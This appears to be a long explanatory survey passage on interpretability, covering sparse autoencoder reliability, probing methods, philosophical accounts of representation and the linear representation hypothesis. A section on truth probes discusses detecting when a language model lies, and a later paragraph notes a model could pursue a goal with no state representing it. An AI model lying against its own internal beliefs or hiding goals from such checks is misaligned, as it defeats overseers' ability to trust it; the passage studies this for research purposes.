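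A dictionary covering 100 colors and 100 shapes would need 200 parts or 10,000 compounds, so only a large SAE can hold the compounds. Compounds also fail on more varied data. Each compound adds equal amounts of color and shape, so no mixture of them can rebuild a patch of blue with no shape, or a pale blue square made of 0.3 blue and 1 square. Whether an SAE uses compounds also depends on how many latents it allows to be active. A TopK SAE that allows one per object has to use compounds, while one that allows two can use the parts and save three entries.

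### Splitting and absorption

Something similar happens in real SAEs through feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite an early case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing files as plain characters, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Splitting is sometimes an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent active on both senses of "bank" that splits into one for "investment bank" and one for "river bank".

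Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The sparsity penalty favors this for the same reason as with the blue square. If the activation for "short" contains one direction for the initial S and another for the word itself, the penalty is 2 with two latents and 1.41 with one latent tilted to cover both. The general latent then works on most S-words but fails on a few, and its label doesn't show which. Researchers can detect this by training a probe for "starts with S" and looking for words where the probe responds strongly and the latent does not.

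Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions had added information, while one that made them worse duplicated something already there. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents tended to help if their similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary had missed some things altogether.

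"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, and it has a sparsity limit of its own. The test shows that a shorter description of the Einstein latent exists, but not whether the network builds the latent from those parts.

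Later work suggests that an SAE's settings cause much of the splitting. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They checked how well each SAE's best single latent picked out texts beginning with the letter "a". As the dictionaries grew, the match first got worse, as splitting would predict, and then recovered in the largest ones. The smaller SAEs were limited to as few as 32 active latents per text, while the largest were allowed 128. When all the SAEs had the same limit, the dip disappeared. This fits the colored shapes example, where a limit of one active latent forces the dictionary to learn compounds and a limit of two does not. The result is less certain to carry over to language models that work token by token, where researchers first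 reported splitting.

### Training twice

If latents were already in the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

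By that standard the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia model, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked sensible. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description where it would be active.

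The figures depend on how researchers train the SAE. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, and it was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap.

A larger study gives a better idea of what the unshared latents are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a close match. On average about 75% did, but few latents were near that average. Many had a match in nearly all the other SAEs, and a smaller group had a match in almost none. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing stable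 latents from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Yet the unstable latents weren't simply noise, because as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE's latents formed different axes through that region, as in Thurstone's rotation. But the region spans roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two regions of that size must overlap considerably.

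There is some evidence on the other side. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method closer to Spearman's, the median was 1%. Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover more of a stable set, starting with the most common items, whereas Paulo and Belrose thought that SAEs diverge as they grow.

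Both measurements could be correct. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, and a dictionary of 131,072 could contain all of them in every run while most of its other entries changed. Together, the experiments suggest that training reliably reproduces a common core of latents but not the long tail of others. The assumption of uniqueness is fairly safe for latents in the core, but a researcher who has trained only one SAE can't tell which latents those are.

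### Random networks

Agreement between runs still wouldn't show that latents reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, they took 100 latents and had a language model describe what activated each one. They then marked tokens in new text, and the language model judged from the description alone whether those tokens activated the latent.

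In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a fresh random vector in place of every token, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations, and the scores fell close to chance.

The structure probably comes from the text. Most words and topics are rare, so language is already sparse, and a random network preserves much of that sparsity. This explanation fits earlier work on chess, where useful concepts needn't be rare and SAEs got much more out of trained networks than random ones. If it is right, the latents from a random network pick out something real, but the hidden structure behind them is a property of the language.

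In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract latents would, whereas in random networks latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from a trained network, and they object to scores that don't reflect this.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network alone and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another they let the directions move during training, but only up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a third they fixed the encoder at random values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents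 match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. So a high score on these tests is poor evidence that training has found the right directions.

### Why the data can't settle it

More data would not remove the difficulty, because in general the data do not determine the hidden causes behind them. Suppose two hidden causes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are independent and each follows the same bell curve. Now define

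$$t_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that produces observations from $s_1$ and $s_2$ could produce the same observations from $t_1$ and $t_2$ by first undoing the rotation. The two accounts predict exactly the same data, even though each $t$ mixes both original causes.

If the process is linear, bell curves are a special case. With most other distributions, a rotation would be detectable. But if the process can be nonlinear, as it is in a neural network, one can stretch each cause's distribution into a bell curve, rotate the causes, and stretch the distributions back. The results are independent and have the original distributions, but they thoroughly mix the original causes. Joshi and colleagues cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019)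 for the result that true latents are not identifiable, meaning that no method can recover them from observations alone without further structure.

SAEs add structure by assuming that every activation is a sum of a few directions. Peng and colleagues consider the case where each activation combines at most $K$ directions from some dictionary, the amount of each direction can be worked out from the activation, and every combination of $K$ directions occurs with freely varying amounts. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe all the activations with shorter codes, and that one with fewer entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ latents at once.

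The compound dictionary gave shorter codes, with one active latent where the parts needed two. This was possible only because red and green never occur together and colors never vary in strength, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Real text is more varied, but it also contains pairs like "short" and its initial S, where one property never occurs without the other. Peng and colleagues show that the directions for such pairs aren't unique even in theory, although a large enough SAE should still correctly identify which inputs activate each latent.

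The theorem also assumes that a sparse dictionary exists. Its conclusion is so strong, they remark, that one might take it as evidence against this assumption, given how much SAEs vary in practice.

Training may not find the unique answer even when one exists. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered only three, although its reconstructions still explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

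An SAE evidently needs much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn the right dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents matched it. After 50 million, 29% did. The paper also proves that two SAEs will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold, one of which is that the latents are identifiable.

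Even with a fixed dictionary, an input can have more than one code. A dictionary with all 15 directions, six for parts and nine for compounds, can encode a blue square exactly as either "blue" plus "square" or "blue square". Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen in general: two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well, and activate different latents on the same input. They propose requiring directions that occur together to be nearly perpendicular, which rules out having "blue", "square" and "blue square" in the same dictionary. SAEs redesigned this way were more stable from run to run. Nelson and colleagues call such stability a prerequisite for finding any true latents, and researchers can measure it even though they can't measure whether a latent is true.

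Causal representation learning, a neighboring field, tries to make hidden variables identifiable by assuming more about where the data come from. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers assume that real, human-interpretable variables generated the observations, and usually that the data include cases where something has changed some of these variables but not others. Under suitable assumptions, they can prove that a method recovers the variables, apart from their order and scale. One such method trains on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. It can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but if they always change together in the data, it will find a single variable that is neither sentiment nor topic.

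These guarantees concern the variables behind the text and do not establish whether a network computes with the same variables. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have no true labels to check against. They prefer to treat identifiability as a claim about what a given set of measurements can determine, rather than about which things exist.

### Useful without being real

Many researchers have responded by dropping the assumption of hidden causes while still using the latents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. One can defend factor analysis in the same way, because a summary of ten exam marks may predict the eleventh whether or not a single ability explains them.

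The defense works well for claims about one latent at a time. Barez and colleagues propose checking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. A latent doesn't have to be unique to pass these tests, so two SAEs might contain different latents for French that could both pass.

If a third of the latents in one training run appear in no other, the lack of a latent for some concept is weak evidence about whether the network represents that concept. Anthropic's researchers thought that even their largest SAE, with about 34 million latents, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that they didn't define precisely what a complete set would be.

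## What "representation" assumes

A researcher who finds a latent that is active on French text will probably say that it represents French. This can mean very little in machine learning, where researchers call any activation between a network's input and its output a representation. Philosophers of mind reserve the word for a state whose function is to stand for something, as a street map's is to stand for streets. A puddle carries information about last night's rain but doesn't represent it in this sense, because it doesn't have that function.

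The philosopher William Ramsey thought the loose usage had made the word meaningless. As Yetman notes in *Representation in large language models* (2025), Ramsey complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". The loose usage would do little harm if people kept to it, but explanations of what models do often need the strict one, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In one of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient he was unwell" and answers that the doctor was unwell. When "he" becomes "she", it answers that the patient was. Someone who explains this by saying that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male means that it would have answered differently if it hadn't represented the doctor that way, which is a stronger claim than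 that it has activations.

### Three levels

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts existing uses of the word "representation" into three levels and does not try to settle on one definition. At Level 1, a representation is a state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must also be useful to the system or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. The paper doesn't treat the higher levels as better, because each level suits different research.

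A researcher establishes a Level 1 claim by recording a state alongside a property and showing that one predicts the other. The usual measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains of it for someone who knows the activation $h$. If half of all texts are French, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An activation that settles the matter carries the whole bit.

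*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, language models would face no special obstacle to representing the world. But this standard is so easy to meet that heart rate would also represent excitement and, because mutual information is symmetrical, excitement would represent heart rate.

Level 1 also doesn't determine which of several correlated things a state represents. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three. Level 1 doesn't explain mistakes either. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as it did without the glasses.

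At Level 1, it is hard even to say what the later layers of a network are for. Processing can lose information about the input but never add any, so the pixels of a photograph represent the dog in it at least as well as any later layer does.

Level 2 deals with this by considering the format of the information. The signal leaving the retina contains the information that a dog is in view, but extracting it would take a complicated calculation. Later visual areas hold that information in a form that a linear decoder can read, which is one meaning of "linear" in this field. The processing in between makes the information easier to use without adding to it. Researchers test for this kind of format by training a simple decoder on the activations.

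The result depends on assumptions about the task and the decoder. The texture of a maze's walls matters to a rat looking for somewhere to climb out, but not to one looking for the way through. An encrypted file represents its contents only to someone with the key. If a decoder fails, the information may be missing or in a format that the decoder can't read.

Once a task is specified, a state can also be wrong. Suppose a brain region responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet" and is always correct. If its task is to help recognize people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about what the task is, and a state can pass every Level 2 test even if the system never uses it.

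For Level 3, researchers have to intervene. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many of its neurons carry information about the direction. Neuroscientists credit one area, MT, with representing the motion because interfering with MT changes the monkey's judgment. Even an intervention may not settle what is represented. Scientists have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's strike, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone learned by sound and won't understand until they learn the language.

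At a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster about which level they thought at and which they published at. The answers varied, but nobody published at a higher level than they thought at. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some researchers who write "represents" based on a decoder think the system actually uses the information.

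### A unit that nothing reads

Suppose a network sorts letters by language, and one of its units, $u$, copies the correct label, with 1 for French and 0 for anything else. Every outgoing weight from $u$ is zero. The network's output is then

$$y = 0 \times u + g(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is whatever the rest of the network computes from the letter $x$. A probe on $u$ identifies French letters with 100% accuracy. Setting $u$ to zero, to its average or to its value on another letter leaves the output exactly as it was.

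At Level 1, $u$ represents French as well as anything could. The same is true at Level 2, because the task depends on language and no format is easier to read than a single number. At Level 3, $u$ doesn't represent French at all. These conclusions don't conflict, because they are based on the same weights and activations. Baker and colleagues also allow for users outside the system, and the researcher with the probe is such a user of $u$.

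The Level 2 conclusion matters to anyone who plans to train the network further. Because $u$ is already active on French letters, training can make the network use that signal by raising $u$'s outgoing weights as soon as doing so would help.

A different network can give the same null result. Suppose two units both copy the label and a later unit takes the larger of their values. On a French letter, removing either unit leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change, but removing both gives 0. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same moment, either of which would have been enough. Unlike fire investigators, researchers can rerun the network with either cause removed, or both.

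In these small examples, we can tell the cases apart by reading the weights. In a large transformer, almost every direction has at least some effect on later layers, and nobody can test every combination of possible backups. This is why the 0.2% effect of the French neuron in the largest Pythia model was hard to interpret.

### How probing lost its authority

From about 2016, researchers trained many probes on language networks to predict properties such as part of speech and grammatical number. If a probe did well, they often wrote that the network encoded or captured the property. Yonatan Belinkov's survey, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), found that people interpreted good scores in several ways, including as evidence that the representations were of high quality and that the information was easy to extract.

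In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman probed networks with random weights that nobody had trained. Probes for syntax did strikingly well on them, though the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. A random network still passes on which word it is reading, and with enough examples a probe can learn for itself that "dog" is a noun. (Random transformers later caused the same embarrassment for sparse autoencoders.)

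In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, its selectivity is 5 points. If a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%, its selectivity is 26 points, and its slightly lower score on parts of speech is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, were not selective.

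Other researchers tried different ways to remove the probe's influence. *DirectProbe* (2021) argued that results depended on how researchers trained the classifier, and instead measured the geometry of the activations directly, including the distances between regions with different labels. *Conditional probing* (2021) measured how much a layer adds to a baseline. If the baseline is the word itself, for example, the layer gets credit only for how much better a probe predicts the part of speech from the word and the layer together than from the word alone.

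These checks improved the evidence for Level 2 claims, but the probe on $u$ would pass all of them. So researchers began changing the activations. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used probes to find the directions that carried a property, removed those directions, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model relied on that property.

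Removing a property cleanly is difficult. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways to fail: the model may still be able to recover the property, or most of the effect may come from damage to correlated properties. It adds that earlier studies had demonstrated these failures only for the stricter goal of preventing a model from learning to use the property with further training. Interpretability research usually asks instead what a model already uses.

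### Harding's tests

Harding's paper gives this work a common standard. It takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property, for a given task, if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The test for information is a successful probe. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, so

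$$I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

where $L$ is the expected loss. If the property has 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls probing an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. That is right for a perfect probe, because a model can't use information that isn't there. An ordinary probe may miss some of it, so its score is only a lower bound on what is present.

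A researcher tests for use by removing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers extract the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, preferably small and linear ones. An ablation counts only if it makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly as they were. The second requirement guards against errors caused by damage to other information. For example, BERT, an earlier language model, might correctly fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". If an intervention meant to remove information about singular and plural also scrambles information about the sentence's grammatical structure, BERT may get the verb wrong because of the scrambled structure.

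The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing the information about grammatical number changes both to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using the information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse on the task, but its output still matches a singular subject.

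The third test is for misrepresentation. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that some state represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT now scores the sentence as more grammatical, the state was misrepresenting the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an intervention of this kind that improved a model's accuracy at matching subjects with verbs.

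The unit $u$ passes the first test but fails the second and third. It fails the third because no change to $u$ could make the output better or worse.

Harding presents these tests as ideals, because no one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. The closer an experiment comes to meeting them, the stronger its evidence. Williams and colleagues cite one practical result of the framework, Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular erasure method, can't distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from a confounding one.

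*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the third test in a form that is easier to run. Researchers insert an activation that carries the property while the model processes an input that lacks it, then check whether the model treats the input as having the property. This induces an error, whereas Harding's version explains an error the model made without intervention. Almost any state that passes the test for use would probably pass this one too, so it adds less than Harding's version.

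Othello-GPT, a well-studied network, does well on the first two tests. It learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello from millions of lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Yetman recounts that Li and colleagues retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, and that 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal, so it had not simply memorized games. Linear probes failed to read whether a square was black or white. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes that could read whether a square was "mine" or "yours", which showed that the earlier probes had been trained to read the right information under the wrong description.

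Nanda and colleagues also added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Late in a game, however, the network often computes its next move before the board state, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. The extent to which it uses its board representation therefore varies within a game.

### Tasks and mistakes

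Yetman accepts much of Harding's account but drops two parts of it. For Yetman, a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, using it enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary.

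Yetman first objects to the reference to a task in Harding's account, on which a state represents a property for one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman argues that it would explain much less if it counted as a map only for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This seems right about what people want from the word "representation", but Yetman's account still depends on tasks through the term "robust". Yetman concedes that whether behavior counts as robust depends partly on the task and the environment. On this point, the two accounts may differ only in whether the researcher names the tasks at the start or when deciding what counts as robust.

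Yetman also drops misrepresentation from the list. Harding wants correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure, but Yetman argues that accuracy alone explains neither. A driver who has an accurate map but a reversed compass will fail reliably. A driver who stays on the highways will do fine even if the map is wrong about all the other streets.

The maps are good counterexamples to a simple link between accuracy and success, but not to Harding's condition that anything that represents must be able to misrepresent. The highway map meets that condition because it misrepresents most of Toronto. To refute the condition, Yetman would need a state that represents something but could never be wrong about it. One candidate, given in a footnote, is knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But the state a person is in when they know something might still be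 a belief that could have been false.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue for a stronger condition in *What does it mean to represent?*, that the system itself must be able to discover its mistake. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move or bite, and can find out that it won't. If a network classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, an observer would call this an error, but on their account the network has correctly detected wrinkles and has no further expectation that could turn out false. They conclude that feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output, don't represent in the full sense.

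By this standard, even a state that passes all of Harding's tests might not count as a representation. It is unclear how far the argument applies to language models. Each step of a transformer is feed-forward, but the model's output becomes part of its next input, and later output can contradict or correct earlier output.

### Truth and belief

The most ambitious use of probes has been to look for what a model believes, in the hope of detecting when its output differs from that belief. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

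The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried to repeat this with Meta's LLaMA 30B. Yetman reports that their probes were between 72% and 97% accurate on six sets of statements, but accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Training on more negated examples didn't fix the problem. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original sets.

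A score below chance is informative here because it can indicate what the probe has learned. A probe that had learned whether the words in a statement usually go together would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it would get every negated statement wrong. For example, it would label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true and "Paris is not the capital of Japan" as false.

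Yetman replies that such a probe has still found information about truth, though indirectly. Neurons early in the visual system respond to patterns of light, yet the brain uses them as information about objects. This is a fair defense of the Level 1 claim for statements like those the probe learned from. It doesn't justify using the probe as a lie detector, which would have to work on other kinds of statements too, and on some negated statements this correlation was reversed.

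Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a state must drive appropriate behavior to count as a belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark responded to both criticisms in 2024. They built new datasets to deal with the failures to generalize, then intervened on the model's activations and made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence that the model uses a representation of truth.

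A representation of truth in a model is not yet evidence of belief, because a model that writes fiction might keep track of what is true in the story without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a belief-like state in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The state should be accurate, coherent (so that it doesn't rate a statement and its negation as both true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. They treat these as matters of degree. They call Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, presumably because a state that sorts statements into true and false can sort one wrongly.

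The requirement of use complicates lie detection. If a belief is a state that drives the model's answers, a lie is an answer that departs from that state. The requirement, as Yetman quotes it, allows for such exceptions because the model need only "tend to use" the state in the role of a belief. A probe for lies therefore has to find a state that usually guides the model's answers but keeps its value when the model lies. Tests on honest answers can't show that the value stays the same during a lie.

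### Knowing without a state for it

Besides asking whether a given state represents something, researchers also start from what a model knows and infer that some state represents it. If a model knows that knights move in an L, for example, they conclude that some state inside it must stand for that rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against this inference in "Styles of Mental Representation".

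Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if a part that affects how the system works stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it is simply built or trained to behave accordingly. For example, a pocket calculator gives the right answer to 7 + 5 without containing a statement of the laws of arithmetic.

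A chess program might store the rule for knights and look it up before each move, or it might have circuits that together produce only legal knight moves, with no part that stands for the rule. Some processing has to be tacit, because of the same regress as with the Arabic feature. Even a program with an explicit picture of the board needs some process that uses the picture to choose a move.

In one of Dennett's examples, a programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the program stated this policy, which resulted from many other rules working together.

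DeepMind's AlphaZero combines both styles. Its network estimates how good a position is, and researchers can read some of these assessments from the activations. The program also searches ahead through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because of something the search found many moves ahead, some variable will record the choice, but there may be no state that represents the reason.

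Behavior alone can't show which style a system uses. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home along a familiar route when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. If she reaches the school, she may have used a map, tried every street, or turned right at every corner out of habit in a town where that happens to work. In the last case, her driving conforms to a rule that she doesn't represent.

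This leaves a gap in Yetman's main argument, which treats representation as the only serious alternative to memorized answers once a model succeeds on unfamiliar inputs. A network could also generalize through tacit processing. Othello-GPT may use both representation and tacit processing. The probes and interventions show a state for each square of the board, but not one that stands for the rule about which moves are legal, and the network doesn't need one to play correctly.

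The same inference affects estimates of how many features a model has. Anthropic's researchers noted that their model could name every London borough, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. They took this as a sign that many features remained to be found. A larger dictionary may well find directions for some of the other boroughs. But the model may not have a separate feature for every borough, just as language models may not have one for every minor public figure they know about, and the SAE is not missing a latent for a borough that has no feature of its own.

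A system could also pursue a goal without representing it. Bacteria behave in ways that tend to maximize their descendants, but nothing inside a bacterium stands for that aim. A language model might likewise pursue a goal consistently because of many separate habits. People could then predict its behavior quite well by assuming it had the goal, but a search for the state that represents the goal would fail.

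## What "linear representation" assumes

A researcher who concludes that a network represents French may also say what form the representation takes, usually a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more French the text. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way in general.

Elhage and colleagues popularized the name "linear representation hypothesis" in their 2022 paper on superposition. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for papers that use the name and found 2 new ones in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also found three earlier papers, none about a network's activations. Many of the recent papers cite the hypothesis as the reason for using linear tools such as probes, steering vectors and sparse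 autoencoders, but don't test it.

These papers don't all mean the same hypothesis, and evidence for one version can be weak evidence for another.

### All features, or some

The popular definition, that networks represent features as directions, doesn't say how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues follow Smith in separating a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. (The strong form is only the linearity half of Smith's strong feature hypothesis.)

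One case is enough to refute the strong form or establish the weak form. Researchers who rely on the hypothesis seem to want an intermediate version, in which most features, or at least the ones they plan to study, are directions, though they rarely state it.

### Kings and queens

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed a regularity in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language network assigns to words. Subtracting "king" from "queen" gave roughly the same list as subtracting "man" from "woman". The pattern looked more general on some tests than on others. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

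Park and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into three claims about pairs of words that differ in a single concept. With $e(x)$ for the model's activation on $x$, and $v$ for a direction from male to female, the claims are roughly these:

- In the subspace form, the pairs share a direction, so $e(\text{queen}) - e(\text{king})$ and $e(\text{woman}) - e(\text{man})$ are both close to $v$, apart from their length.
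- In the measurement form, a linear probe can measure the concept, for example by computing $e(x) \cdot v$.
- In the intervention form, adding the direction changes the concept, so $e(\text{king}) + \alpha v$ is close to $e(\text{queen})$ for some number $\alpha$.

Park and colleagues tied the three together by choosing a suitable way to measure angles, but their argument covers only the model's last layer. There the model itself works by multiplying vectors. Each possible next word $y$ has an output vector $u(y)$, and the model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(e(x) \cdot u(y))$. Comparing two words gives

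$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = e(x) \cdot \big(u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})\big)$$

At the last layer, the difference between two words' output vectors is automatically a direction along which one can measure which word the model gives the higher probability. The network's design does not guarantee such a direction in the middle layers. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure there, and Lee and colleagues list why this happens as an open problem.

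The intervention form holds much better for some behaviors than for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality on Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun made each steering vector by averaging the differences between activations for answers that showed a behavior and answers that didn't. Steering worked more reliably where those differences pointed in similar directions, that is, where the subspace form was closer to true.

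Braun also made several vectors for the same behavior from different types of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This supports the claim that a behavior has a direction, but not that it has only one, as the phrase "*the* direction" implies.

### One list of numbers, two kinds of object

Researchers use directions to push activations in steering and to measure them in probing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that these two kinds of direction are different mathematical objects, because they change differently when someone rewrites the activations in new coordinates. It is natural to treat them as the same thing because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

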